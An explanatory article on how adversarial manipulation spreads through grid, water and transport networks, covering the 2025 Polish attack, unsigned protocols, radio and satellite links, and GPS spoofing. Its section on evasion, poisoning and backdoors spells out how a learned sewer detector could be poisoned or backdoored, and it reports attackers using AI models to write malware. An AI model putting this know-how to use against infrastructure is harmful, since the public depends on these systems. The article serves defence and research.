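# How adversarial manipulation spreads through power, water and transport networks

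## How these networks use data, and how one false input can spread

Power grids, water systems and transport networks depend on measurements. Thousands of small devices, many at unstaffed sites, report voltages, water levels and train positions to computers elsewhere, which turn the reports into commands. Engineers call this equipment operational technology because, unlike office computers, it senses or changes something physical. Learned models now do some of the computing. These are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

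Adversarial manipulation is a deliberate change to data or to a model, chosen to make a system decide wrongly. Because other parts of the network use each device's reports, an attacker who takes over one device, or alters its messages in transit, can affect equipment they never touched. The attack usually starts at a weak node or an unsecured data flow. A weak node is a device or site that is easier to compromise than the parts of the network that act on its messages. An unsecured data flow is a channel whose receiver cannot verify who sent the data or whether anyone changed it, and many radio, satellite and field links are unsecured in this way.

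### From a sensor to a command

The basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, makes the correction. The sensor then measures the result and the loop repeats, with each cycle taking from milliseconds to minutes.

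A reading of the power flowing through a substation goes first to a field computer, either a programmable logic controller (PLC) or a remote terminal unit (RTU), which runs the site's equipment and reports on it. Some field devices can act on their own programming without waiting for the control centre. The reading then travels by telephone line, fibre, radio or satellite to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings and sends commands for the whole network. In one layout described by NIST, the control centre requests data from its field devices at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, and also monitors for alarms from the sites.

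Software at the control centre combines the reading with thousands of other imperfect measurements to calculate the most likely condition of the whole grid, a process called state estimation. Recorded demand is also used in forecasts. PJM, which operates the grid for more than 67 million people in the eastern United States, regularly prepares a "five-minute forecast" of demand, which looks six hours ahead. According to PJM's *Load Forecasting*, a program uses that forecast to select the cheapest mix of power plants that can meet demand within the limits of the transmission lines. Generators receive the selection as instructions, which local controllers carry out, so a reading from one substation can help set the output of a power station that may be hundreds of kilometres away.

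Water and rail networks have the same arrangement. In NIST's rail example, the SCADA system collects the status of trains, signals and traction power from each section of track, and can stop a train before it enters a section that is flooded or occupied. A false flood report would pass through this loop just as a true one does, and could stop a train.

Loops can also sit inside one another, so that the inner loop's set point comes from a value measured in the outer one. If that value is wrong, the inner controller can work perfectly and still drive its equipment to the wrong state.

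### Where the learned models sit

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, sorts the uses of AI by network level. Predictive models are used at levels from field devices up to site-wide supervision, and some modern PLCs run small ones. Large language models are mostly used higher up, in business networks, where they may process data exported from the plant.

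A typical use of data in power networks is forecasting demand. Wu, Walter and Giacomoni (2024), in *Hourly Electricity Load Forecasting Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, tested four kinds of machine-learning model for PJM, training them on the past seven years of data. The inputs included the calendar, temperature, dew point, wind speed, cloud cover, and electricity demand at the current hour, the same hour yesterday and the same hour on an earlier weekday. Because each demand figure is used more than once, a wrong one can distort both this afternoon's forecast and tomorrow afternoon's, and it stays in the training data for years unless somebody corrects the archive. PJM (2023) describes dispatchers modifying the forecast throughout their shift, which provides a human check on the output.

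South West Water, a utility in England, has around 12,000 level monitors in its sewers. The University of Exeter, in *Researchers develop AI to help South West Water detect pipeline problems*, describes an anomaly detection system that learns the normal conditions for each part of the network and flags departures from them, so that the company can send a crew to a suspected blockage.

Detectors can also check the sensors. *AI-Based Sensor Anomaly Detection for Collection System Sensor Networks* describes a model that estimates each sensor's reading from those of nearby sensors, and a set of rules that uses the difference between the estimate and the actual reading to decide whether the sensor is faulty. This is a sensible way to catch one faulty sensor, but that sensor's reading also enters the estimates for its neighbours, and could in principle cause working sensors to be flagged as faulty.

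In transport, AI systems can use data to control traffic signals. *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), from the U.S. Department of Transportation, describes a controller that has run a busy junction since August 2025. It tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, simulates the traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best timing from a set of allowable signal plans. Time spent in traffic at the junction fell by about 30 percent. As the Department describes it, the controller chooses by simulation, so it is not purely learned, and the list of allowable plans limits what a false input could make it do. The Department's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) describes a strictly learned controller. Its control rule came from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network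 improves by trial and reward, and took account of congestion upstream. In simulation, it cut total time spent by up to 19 percent compared with the city's own signal plan.

These uses differ in how easily a person can check the model's output before it has a physical effect. A dispatcher can overrule a forecast, and a sewer crew can lift a manhole cover and look, but nobody can review a signal controller's decisions ten times a second. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

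### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An attacker can target a machine-learning model while it is being trained, while it is in use, or both. NIST (2025) names each case in its taxonomy of these attacks, and a sewer-blockage detector can illustrate all of them.

Evasion means altering the input to a trained model so that the model gives the wrong output. Suppose a blockage is forming and water is rising in the manhole behind it. The attacker changes the readings from that manhole just enough to keep them within the range the detector classes as normal, so no alarm sounds. The detector is undamaged and works again as soon as true readings return.

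Poisoning means corrupting the data or updates used to train a model. Here the attacker adds records to the archive that falsely show high water on ordinary days. When the utility next retrains the detector, the detector learns to treat high water as normal. Real blockages may then go unreported, even if the attacker is no longer present.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker adds training records in which one odd pattern of readings is always labelled "normal", whatever the water level. The detector performs well on ordinary tests because they do not contain the pattern. Later, the attacker sends the pattern during a real blockage, and the alarm stays off. The attacker usually needs access to both the training data and the live readings, although NIST notes that control of the training software can also be enough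 to plant a backdoor.

False data injection, which differs from all of these, means replacing or altering measurements so that the system's estimate of its own state is wrong. It works against systems that use plain arithmetic as well as those that use neural networks. It becomes evasion when the attacker chooses the false values to make a learned model err.

### Four routes of spread

A compromise in one place can affect another through access, false data, a shared model or physical effect. These four categories were devised for this reference. NIST classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which works well for a single model but does not show how an attack's effects spread between sites.

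An attack can spread through *access*, when an intruder uses one device's connections to take control of another. In Poland in December 2025, an attack spread this way from a wind farm to a heat and power plant. Every reading on the network may be correct while this happens. The defenses are standard computer security measures, and NIST recommends separating office networks from control networks and giving people different accounts on each.

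An attacker who gets false data into one part of a network can affect other parts without a second break-in. The first part accepts the wrong value and passes on either that value or something calculated from it, and the devices downstream then work correctly but with wrong data. NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), a draft from Britain's electricity system operator, explains that forecasts of demand and generation feed secondary forecasts, such as how much reserve the grid will need and how power will flow across it, so an error in the first set carries into the second. NESO also used to buy all its weather forecasts from one vendor, which it now calls a "critical and single source of error", and it has begun to take in others. A second, independent source helps only if someone compares it with the first. NESO had ordinary mistakes in mind, but a deliberate error would spread the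 same way.

The third route is a *shared model*, where corruption reaches everyone who uses it. NIST finds that attacks on the model itself are most prevalent in federated learning and the supply chain. In federated learning, many participants train a model jointly by sending updates to a server that combines them. In the supply chain, a supplier's product may arrive with malicious code already inside. Utilities depend on such suppliers. Raleigh Water's *Machine Learning Projects* lists tools from several outside firms, including one that warns of sewer overflows using 51 flow meters and 5 level monitors. If a firm sold one corrupted model to fifty utilities, all fifty would have the fault, even those whose own sensors and networks were sound.

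*Physical effects* can spread without a data connection. When part of a network fails or closes, its load moves elsewhere. Current shifts to the remaining power lines, and traffic from a closed road fills nearby roads.

An attack can switch routes as it spreads. An intruder might gain access to an RTU, send false data from it and cause a physical failure somewhere else. CISA lists "cascading compromise" among the possible results of manipulating AI systems, and separately warns that AI decisions could raise the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly. Cascading compromise is closest to the access route, while cascading failure could involve false data, physical effects or both, which need different defences.

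### Three power lines

To see how the physical route works, suppose three parallel lines supply a town that draws 120 megawatts (MW), so each line carries 40 MW. Each is rated at 50 MW, and protective equipment disconnects, or trips, any line that goes above its rating. If one line trips, the other two must carry 60 MW each. That is above their rating, so they trip too and the town loses its supply.

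If the town instead draws 90 MW, each of the three lines carries 30 MW. If one line trips, the other two carry 45 MW each and stay in service.

The initial fault is the same in both cases, and only the spare capacity differs. More generally, if *n* equal lines each carry a load *L*, losing one leaves *nL*/(*n* − 1) on each of the others, and the fault stops there if that load is within each line's rating. For three lines rated at 50 MW, the limit is 33⅓ MW each. Above that limit, losing one line overloads the other two and causes a blackout.

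Operators can sometimes relieve overloaded lines by load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep supply and demand in balance. If they shed 20 MW of demand before the two overloaded lines trip, the remaining 100 MW puts exactly 50 MW on each, and both lines stay in service.

False data can defeat such precautions. Suppose altered measurements show 30 MW on each line when the true figure is 40. The operators believe they have a comfortable margin and change nothing. The next ordinary fault, such as a fallen tree, then takes out all three lines, even though the attacker has not touched any of them.

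The three-line example helps explain why margin matters, but it is a poor guide to where a failure in a real grid would spread. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (Meyur, 2022) explains that protective relays respond to measured voltage, current and impedance, and that generators can also fall out of step with one another. Meyur cites industry data in which relay failures contributed to more than 70 percent of major disturbances. A cascade also does not have to spread to the nearest equipment. In Meyur's simulations, massive physical damage in Washington, DC caused outages that stayed inside the city, while the loss of a single critical substation outside it caused widespread outages.

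### Cascades, common weaknesses and the role of AI

The three lines are an example of a cascade, a sequence in which each failure or wrong decision causes the next. A common weakness is a flaw present at many sites, which lets an attacker hit them all at once without anything passing between them. In the first hour the two can look alike, with one site failing after another. If the first site had kept working, the rest would have been safe in a cascade but would still have failed with a common weakness. Separating the sites would not have prevented those failures, because the flaw is present at each site and has to be repaired there.

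A shared weakness can also set off a cascade. In the safe case, each line carries 30 MW, which leaves enough margin for the loss of one line at a time. But if the protective devices on all the lines share a flaw, an attacker could use it to open two lines together, leaving 90 MW on the third, which would trip. The network could survive losing two lines at once only if each carried no more than 16⅔ MW, a third of its rating, and few owners would want to pay for lines they use so lightly. NIST similarly warns that the extensive redundancy designers build into SCADA systems to handle faults may not be sufficient against a malicious attack.

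"AI attack" is another phrase with two meanings. It can mean deceiving a learned model, as with the sewer detector, or using AI as a tool, for instance to write an intrusion program, against a target that may contain no learned model. A PLC that accepts commands from any sender is a weak node whether a person or a language model wrote the program that reaches it, although AI may well shorten the attacker's work. Someone could also mislead a learned forecast without AI, by changing one number by hand. NIST likewise separates attacks that exploit the statistical nature of models from conventional attacks on the computers that run them.

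An attacker who cannot inspect an AI model may build an imitation of it, called a surrogate model, and use that to work out which inputs will deceive the original. This can succeed because false inputs designed against one model often work on another.

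## Poland, December 2025: from a wind farm to a heat and power plant

On 29 December 2025, during low temperatures and snowstorms in Poland, an attacker struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants, which produce electricity and heat in a single process. The attack on the smaller plant began at a wind farm that had no dealings with the plant. The attacker used access to one device to reach the next, and eventually stopped the plant's turbine.

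Most public knowledge of the attacks comes from two reports by CERT Polska, the national team that handles computer security incidents. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from January 2026, covers the farms, the company and the larger plant, which heats almost half a million customers. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, from August 2026, covers the smaller plant, which heats about 50,000 residents and whose case took more than three months to solve. The attacker did not try to extort a ransom, and CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson.

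### The farms and the larger plant

Each farm delivers its electricity through a grid connection point, a substation that usually has no staff on site. A transformer there raises the voltage to 110 kilovolts, and the regional grid company, called the distribution system operator, monitors and controls the connection remotely. Every substation in the attack had a firewall that also served as the gateway for engineers working from elsewhere. Anyone on the internet could reach the gateway's login, and a password was enough to get in.

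The attacker wiped the firewalls afterwards, so nobody knows exactly how the attacker got into each one. Some had had known security flaws for long periods. CERT Polska also has information that companies in this industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites. If that happened here, one stolen password could have opened many of the firewalls. Either way, the farms appear to have had a common weakness, the same kind of open gateway at each site.

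Once inside, the attacker disabled the RTUs that linked each substation to the grid company. At most farms, the attacker loaded corrupted firmware, the device's built-in software, which made the RTU restart endlessly. Newer versions of these RTUs can check a digital signature and refuse firmware that the manufacturer did not issue, but the check is off by default and nobody had turned it on. Turning it on might not have stopped the attack, because the versions in use had a flaw that let an attacker bypass the check.

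The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating. The attacker had enough access to interrupt generation too. According to the analyses that CERT Polska cites, losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. For the farms, at least, the technical analysis does not support a senior minister's earlier statement that the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout, as recounted in The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

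Intruders had been active at the larger heat and power plant since March 2025, although investigators could not confirm that the same intruder was responsible in spring and in December. By December the attacker controlled the system that manages staff accounts and computer settings, and used it to send a wiper, a program that destroys files, to machines across the network. Antivirus software did not recognise the wiper, but a separate security product stopped it after it had started running on more than 100 machines. The product used decoy files that raise an alarm when anything starts to change them. This worked against a wiper nobody had seen before because the decoys respond to what a program does and need no prior record of it. The attacker tried again the same day with a slightly altered version, which also failed.

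### Five hops to the turbine

The attacker's route to the smaller plant began at the firewall of one of the wind farms. This firewall let outside engineers in and also kept the substation's internal networks separate from one another. The attacker had administrator rights on it, so they could reach every part of the substation.

One part contained a cellular router, which carried the RTU's reports to the grid company. Polish grid companies require traffic between their own network and an RTU to pass over a serial link, a simple cable connection that makes it harder for someone who has taken over a substation to get into the grid company's systems. The wind farm complied. However, the router also had an ordinary network port, connected to a network that the firewall managed, and anyone with the password could change the router's settings through that port. The grid company had set no requirements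 for it. The installer had replaced the factory password, and CERT Polska could not establish whether the attacker had obtained the new one or exploited a flaw in the router.

The router's SIM card connected it to the grid company's private mobile network, or private APN (access point name), which runs over ordinary mobile masts but accepts only devices with the right SIM cards. Companies trust such networks because outsiders cannot reach them directly from the internet. The attacker had access through the router, and from 18 December they searched the network for other devices and found one at the heat and power plant.

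That device was a PLC with a built-in cellular modem, which the plant used to exchange data with the grid company. Its administration page accepted connections from the private network and still had the factory password. The PLC could not distinguish a wind farm's router from the grid company's control centre, so the page's security depended on nobody hostile being on the network.

The final hop was from this PLC to the ones that ran the plant. This PLC was connected to the plant's SCADA system and to the networks containing the controllers for its main processes, which treated it as part of the plant. The attacker also tried to log in to the plant's firewall and failed, then failed again three days later. The firewall was better protected than the PLC, but the attacker did not need it because they had come in through the modem.

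On Christmas Day the attacker connected to three of the plant's controllers, most likely to study them, and did no known damage until the 29th.

### How a private network joined two unrelated sites

The Record points out that the wind farm and the plant shared only the mobile network. Both were on it because they had to exchange data with the grid company, and they had no reason to exchange data with each other. But the network's configuration let any device on it connect to any other, which CERT Polska calls a misconfiguration.

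Suppose 100 sites share such a network. The grid company needs 100 connections, one to each site. If every site can also reach every other site, that adds 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 possible connections that nobody needs. Each site's security then depends partly on the other 99, including sites whose operators its owner has never dealt with and whose passwords its owner cannot check.

The word "private" may have led people to overlook this. A SIM card controls which devices can join the network, but it doesn't identify who is operating them afterwards. Theft of a router is an obvious danger, and the network operator can respond by cancelling the SIM card. Here the router stayed in place with its legitimate card while somebody else gave it instructions.

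CERT Polska surveyed other organisations with private mobile networks and found that the same configuration is common in Poland. It believes it is also widespread abroad. To its knowledge, this was the first real attack to enter an industrial control network by this route.

### The outage and the suspected contractor

On 29 December the attacker was active inside the plant from about 5:30 a.m. Plant staff later told investigators that the controllers had gone into stop mode, with new passwords that prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them. The steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water stopped, which interrupted heat and electricity production. The attacker also reset ten network devices and gave them unusable addresses, which slowed repairs. The timing of these changes suggests that a program made them.

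Staff began to restore the plant at about 7:30, although the intruder remained in the network until about 10:10. They returned the controllers to factory settings and loaded backup copies of the control programs. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. None of the defences along the route had stopped the attack. The plant recovered quickly because staff had backups and used them.

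Maintenance was under way, so the staff at first assumed that one of the contractor's engineers had made a mistake. This was reasonable, because engineers routinely stop controllers and set passwords on them, and a turbine that stops during maintenance does not suggest sabotage. The plant reported the event for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew what had happened elsewhere that day, and it now urges organisations to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The Record notes that NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity law, has more limited reporting requirements.

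The investigators then had to trace the attack back from the stopped turbine with much of the evidence gone. Resetting the controllers had shortened the outage but erased their logs. The attacker had damaged the PLC that had the modem so badly that a laboratory could recover nothing from it. Analysts first suspected that this PLC had been accidentally exposed to the internet, but a check of Polish internet addresses ruled that out. They made progress only after learning that the PLC had a SIM card for the grid company's network. The mobile carrier's records and the wind farm's router then helped them reconstruct the route. The attacker had reset the router, but it ran an old version of its software that kept its event log through a reset.

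Poland's prime minister said in January that the attacks had hit two heat and power plants, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Polish Power Plant Controls via Private Cellular Network*. The public therefore knew of a second victim well before the August report, which added the attackers' route.

In July 2026, Britain and the European Union formally blamed the December attacks on Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. The security companies ESET and Dragos had first attributed the attacks to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, but CERT Polska matched the attacker's servers and routers to a different group, which The Record describes as linked to the FSB. The Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out such operations. The European Union's statement, *Cyber / Russia*, refers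 to "combined heating and power plants" in the plural, which may include the smaller plant, but CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on that plant in its August report.

### Where the route could have been cut

CERT Polska makes eight recommendations to organisations that use private mobile networks. Five would have blocked the attacker at a particular hop. The table lists these five by hop and adds measures for the first two hops, which the recommendations do not cover.

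| Hop | What let the attacker through | What would have cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet to the wind farm's firewall | A password was enough to log in | A second login check (not among the eight) |
| Firewall to cellular router | The router's settings were reachable from a network the firewall managed | A rule for that port, like the one for the serial link (not among the eight) |
| Router across the private network | Any device could connect to any other | Isolating the devices from one another |
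| Private network to the plant's PLC with a modem | The administration page was open to the network and had its factory password | Closing the page to the network; changing the password |
| That PLC to the plant's own controllers | The plant's network treated it as an internal device | Treating the private network as untrusted; permitting only the connections the plant needs |

Isolating the devices would have given the most protection for the least work. The network's operator can make that change centrally, and it protects every site, including those with poor passwords. Each site would still be connected to the grid company, because that is the network's purpose, so the serial-link rule would still be necessary.

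The plant, however, did not run the mobile network and may have been unable to check how it was set up. CERT Polska advises organisations in that position to treat the private network as no safer than the internet. The plant could have followed this advice without anyone else's cooperation by putting a barrier between the PLC with the modem and everything else, and letting through only the few kinds of traffic that the grid company needed.

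Changing the factory password is the easiest remedy but probably the least reliable. The attacker got into the wind farm's router even though its password had already been changed.

The other three recommendations would not have blocked any hop. Monitoring the traffic between the plant and the private network might have exposed the attacker, who was in the plant's network for eleven days before doing damage. Storing logs centrally would have preserved a copy when the attacker destroyed the PLC. Including private networks in security tests could have revealed the misconfiguration before anyone used it.

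### The public record on deceived models

The Polish attack did not deceive a learned model, and neither report describes any false readings. The attacker stopped equipment directly and cut off communications. Control room operators know something is wrong when a wind farm disappears from their screens, whereas false data injection gives no such warning if the readings are believable. An attacker able to replace an RTU's firmware could in principle have made it report false values, which might then have misled a forecast or a detector, but there is no sign that this attacker tried.

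In its January report, CERT Polska concluded that a large language model had probably written much of the wiper used against the manufacturing company, partly because the code contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The wiper overwrote about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but its method was slower than overwriting the whole file.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented attack on a power, water or transport network in which someone deceived a learned model. The most systematic evidence concerns energy. In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, Sánchez Collado (2026) used a language model to sort almost 800 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms caused by AI systems. Few were related to energy. The closest matches included a smoke alarm that could silence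 itself by accident and fraudsters who imitated a chief executive's voice to deceive a person at a British energy firm. None of the listed cases involved a deceived grid model.

The latest incident listed in this search is from October 2024, so the search offers little evidence about the past two years. In a trial on a different database, the sorting method recognised only 77 of 100 energy-related incidents.

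In September 2022, attackers placed fake orders with Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, which sent drivers to a single address in western Moscow. *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow* (Holroyd, 2022) describes a traffic jam that lasted, by one account, more than two hours. The fake orders blocked the road even for drivers who had nothing to do with the company. The article does not establish whether a learned model assigned the orders, and a simple program that sends the nearest free driver would have made the same mistake.

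The other case is an intrusion at a Mexican water and drainage utility, part of a campaign against government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026), the intruder used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI for core parts of the campaign, and tried to get from the utility's office network into its control systems. As with the Polish wiper, the attacker used AI models as tools.

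Researchers, by contrast, have successfully attacked grid models many times. Sánchez Collado surveyed 34 studies of such attacks, nearly all aimed at making a model give wrong answers. Only four studies published their attack code, and in two of them the code was missing files or modules, so outsiders can reproduce little of this work exactly.

There may be no known real cases because attackers have not needed to deceive a model while factory passwords still work, or because nobody has recognised such an attack. Staff at the Polish plant saw the turbine stop and still attributed it to a contractor's mistake. A demand forecast that was a few percent too low would attract far less attention, since forecasts are often wrong for ordinary reasons.

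## Radio, satellite and field links that carry commands and readings unprotected

The attacker in Poland had to take control of one device after another. On some links an attacker can skip that work, because the receiver acts on any correctly formatted message, whoever sent it.

### Encryption and authentication

Encryption scrambles a message so that outsiders cannot read it. Authentication leaves the message readable but lets the receiver check who sent it and whether anyone changed it on the way. The usual method is signing. In the simplest form of signing, two devices share a secret key. The sender uses the message and the key to calculate a short tag, and sends the tag with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. If somebody has changed "level 2.1 metres" to "level 3.9 metres", the tags differ and the receiver discards the message.

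A signed message also needs a counter or a time stamp. Without one, an attacker could record a genuine command to open a valve and send it again a week later, and its signature would still be valid. Engineers call this a replay attack.

Authentication matters more than encryption against false data injection. Encryption can keep an outsider from reading a reservoir level but may not stop them from changing the reported level, because some ciphers let an attacker alter an encrypted message without being able to read it. Most modern encryption includes signing, but Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* notes that operators still need to verify that their systems enforce the signature check. Keeping readings secret still helps somewhat, because an attacker could use recorded readings to build a surrogate model.

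According to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, most operational technology networks run without either protection.

### Why older industrial protocols lack signatures

Control centres and field devices commonly exchange readings and commands using protocols such as Modbus, which dates from 1979, and DNP3, from the early 1990s. Their designers wanted reliable communication, often over dedicated cables that outsiders would have had trouble reaching. A basic Modbus message specifies an action but contains nothing that proves who sent it. On serial cables, it ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message, which reveals errors caused by electrical noise. The checksum does not protect against deliberate changes, because anyone can recalculate it without knowing a secret. Basic DNP3 messages include the sender's address, but the receiver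 cannot tell whether it is genuine.

DNP3 and Modbus both have secure versions. DNP3 Secure Authentication adds a check based on secret keys, and Modbus Security sends Modbus messages through TLS, which also protects web browsing. CISA said in February 2026, in guidance quoted by the government-technology news site MeriTalk, that secure industrial protocols had been available "for over two decades". Owners often leave them switched off, even on equipment that supports them, so that the equipment will work with older devices.

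CISA interviewed operators in water, transport, energy, chemicals and food for that guidance. According to Help Net Security, they said that upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component originally did, sometimes with licence fees on top. Some also worried about delay. One substation standard allows certain protective messages no more than 3 milliseconds from end to end, and an old processor may not be able to sign and check a message that fast.

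Operators also feared that a receiver might discard an urgent safety message because a certificate had expired. A certificate is a digital document that confirms which device a key belongs to, and it is valid only for a set period. CISA considers signing safer than full encryption in this respect, because an unencrypted message stays readable after the certificate expires. Someone still has to decide in advance whether the receiver should act on such a message, and it is often unclear who. Control engineers look after the field devices, while a separate security team looks after the certificates.

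A cheaper option is to install gateways, which sign and encrypt traffic from older devices before it leaves a site and check it at the other end. The devices need no changes, but traffic between each device and its gateway remains unprotected.

### Radio commands to street lamps and solar plants

In *BlinkenCity*, Bräunlein and Melette (2024) traced a radio switch in a Berlin street lamp to an unsecured broadcast system run by the company EFR. Its three long-wave transmitters send commands to receivers in Germany, Austria, Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia. Around 300 customers, mostly energy companies, use the system to control street lamps, electricity tariffs, heat pumps, and solar and wind plants. It also helps to correct regional imbalances in the German grid. The channel runs one way, so a receiver cannot use it to confirm what it has done.

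The researchers recorded the broadcasts and found that the switching commands were neither encrypted nor signed. They then bought used receivers and built a small laboratory transmitter. The receivers acted on forged commands in both of the system's message formats. They also accepted a forged time signal, which made them carry out actions scheduled for another hour. Positive Security's *BlinkenCity* (2025), the written version of the researchers' talk, describes a further test in which forged commands cut the output of a real solar installation from about 2.5 kilowatts to zero. The transmitter had a range of about one metre.

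The claim that the same weakness could black out Europe rests on estimates. Neither EFR nor the German regulator had a figure for the total power under radio control, so the researchers estimated it themselves, but only for Germany.

| Equipment | Estimated capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Solar plants under 30 kW | 4 GW | Plants marked as remotely controllable in the national register |
| Solar plants of 30–100 kW | 10 GW | The law requires remote control, and nearly all use this kind |
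| Solar plants over 100 kW | 6 GW | Rough extrapolation from few known cases |
| Wind farms | 20 GW | Five companies that EFR had named as examples; current use unconfirmed |
| Storage heaters, heat pumps and car chargers | 20 GW | Comparison of several sets of statistics |

The total is 60 gigawatts (GW), of which 40 GW is supply and 20 GW is demand. Half of the supply is wind, which is one of the least certain figures. The total also includes capacity that an attacker could rarely use together, since sun and wind seldom peak at the same time and heating equipment runs little on a hot afternoon.

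Even so, a much smaller amount could be serious. The European grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), and its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Automatic load shedding begins at 49 Hz. The researchers cite a rule of thumb that a sudden shortfall of 18 GW would lower the frequency of a fully loaded grid by 1 Hz. In May 2021 the grid suddenly lost 3.32 GW in Poland and its frequency fell to 49.84 Hz, which gives a similar figure of about 21 GW per hertz. Even if the 60 GW estimate is nearly three times too high, an attacker who could switch all of the equipment at once could still push the frequency down to 49 Hz.

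It is much less certain that anyone could do so. An attacker would have to either overpower EFR's transmitters with stronger signals or take control of them. The researchers calculated that one rogue transmitter would override EFR's signal in only part of Germany, so overpowering it nationwide would take several. Their only outdoor trial used low power on an amateur radio band and did not try to overpower another signal.

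According to Bräunlein and Melette, EFR publicly denied in December 2024 that a network of independent transmitters could overpower its own. Earlier that month, its lawyers had written that this would take many transmitters more than 200 metres high. The denial concerns the reach of an attack, not the number of gigawatts, and leaves open the second approach, which the researchers think a hostile state would be more likely to choose. Albert Moser, a professor of power systems at RWTH Aachen University, told *Der Spiegel* that an attack "of this magnitude" could cause the first Europe-wide power outage. His comment supports the researchers on the consequences of such an attack but does not settle whether anyone could carry it out.

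EFR had known about part of the problem since 2013, when university researchers reported the unprotected time signal. It had developed an encrypted replacement by 2015, but told Bräunlein and Melette that "the market did not demand it". It also said it had not intended the receivers for large power plants, but one of Germany's largest solar parks had four, each controlling about 20 megawatts. EFR said it would warn customers against this use.

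The long-wave system still has 1.35 million receivers, according to the website of EFR, which also offers control through mobile networks and other newer links. Germany has approved encrypted smart-meter gateways as a successor, but the schedule in early 2025 left the largest plants until 2028 or later. Positive Security argued for upgrading the large plants first, because there are only a few hundred of them, compared with hundreds of thousands of small ones.

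Any replacement for a broadcast system needs a different kind of signature from the shared-key one described above. If a million receivers held the same secret key, anyone who extracted it from a second-hand unit could forge commands to all of them. Public-key signatures avoid this because only the transmitter holds the signing key, and the receivers hold a second key that can only check signatures.

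### Readable traffic on satellite links

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator and repeats the signals it receives, often across much of a continent. Companies use these satellites to reach sites that have no cable. In *Don't Look Up*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) recorded signals from 39 satellites over seven months, using a consumer-grade dish on a roof in California. Half of the links they examined carried internet traffic that anyone with similar equipment could read.

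One link belonged to the Comisión Federal de Electricidad, a Mexican electric utility with 46 million customers. Readable traffic on the link included repair orders with customers' names and addresses, reports of equipment failures, and web forms that listed substations. Some records identified the power supply to military zones and government buildings. The team also found control-system traffic from other utilities but withheld the details while it notified the owners.

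The satellite industry knows how to encrypt. Two-thirds of the television channels in the study scrambled their signals to keep out people who had not paid, compared with 10 percent of the other channels that could have done so. Operators have an incentive to leave internal traffic unencrypted, because encryption can require an extra licence and use up capacity. Panasonic, which provides internet access on aircraft, told the researchers that it could lose 20–30 percent of its capacity. Some emergency services deliberately leave their calls unencrypted to make the connection as reliable as possible.

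Other owners believed they were already protected. An Alaskan telecoms company found that its encrypted tunnel ended at the satellite modem, so its traffic crossed the satellite link unencrypted. Operators had no warning of such errors because a network works just as well without encryption. Many organisations treated the satellite link as part of their own internal network, much as the Polish companies treated their private mobile network.

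The study does not show that anyone could have sent these utilities a false command. Zhang and colleagues only listened to signals going from central hubs to remote sites, so they did not see the readings that the sites sent back. An unencrypted message may still carry a signature, and an attacker would also need a way to transmit a forged message into the link. Other researchers have injected signals into satellite modems, but this team did not try to. The traffic would still help an attacker plan, since a list of failed equipment suggests where a network has little spare capacity.

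### False positions and false time

Ships, aircraft and many clocks depend on signals from navigation satellites. A GPS receiver calculates its position and the time from when the signals arrive. The open civilian GPS signal is weak by the time it reaches the ground, and it carries no signature. An attacker can jam it, which leaves the receiver with no position, or spoof it by sending a false signal that makes the receiver calculate the wrong position. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation messages, but this helps only receivers built to check the signatures.

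On 9 November 2026, jamming affected around 140 commercial aircraft over the North Sea for about 20 minutes. LondonLovesBusiness' *Russian warship suspected of jamming 140 planes off UK coast* reports that analysts traced it to a single transmitter about 190 miles from England. They suspect a Russian warship that was escorting sanctioned cargo vessels. The aircraft had other ways to navigate, and no airline reported disrupted flights. Britain's air traffic control provider received no reports from pilots that day. Signatures would not have helped, because they cannot stop anyone from blocking a signal.

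Spoofing can mislead several systems at once. According to OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка* ("Digital Trap"), a Ukrainian summary of a report in *The Telegraph*, the false position passes from an aircraft's GPS receiver to its other systems. GPS also supplies the cockpit clock and the ground-proximity warning system. An aircraft over Poland recently appeared to be in Lima. The article reports 27 spoofed flights on 1 August 2023, then 1,394, 806 and 1,444 on the same date in the next three years. Four single days are too few to establish a trend, but they show that spoofing is now routine. Most of these aircraft were probably not the intended targets, since armies use false signals to confuse drones. Experts think a crash is unlikely because pilots have instruments that need no outside signal, although spoofing over mountains would be more dangerous.

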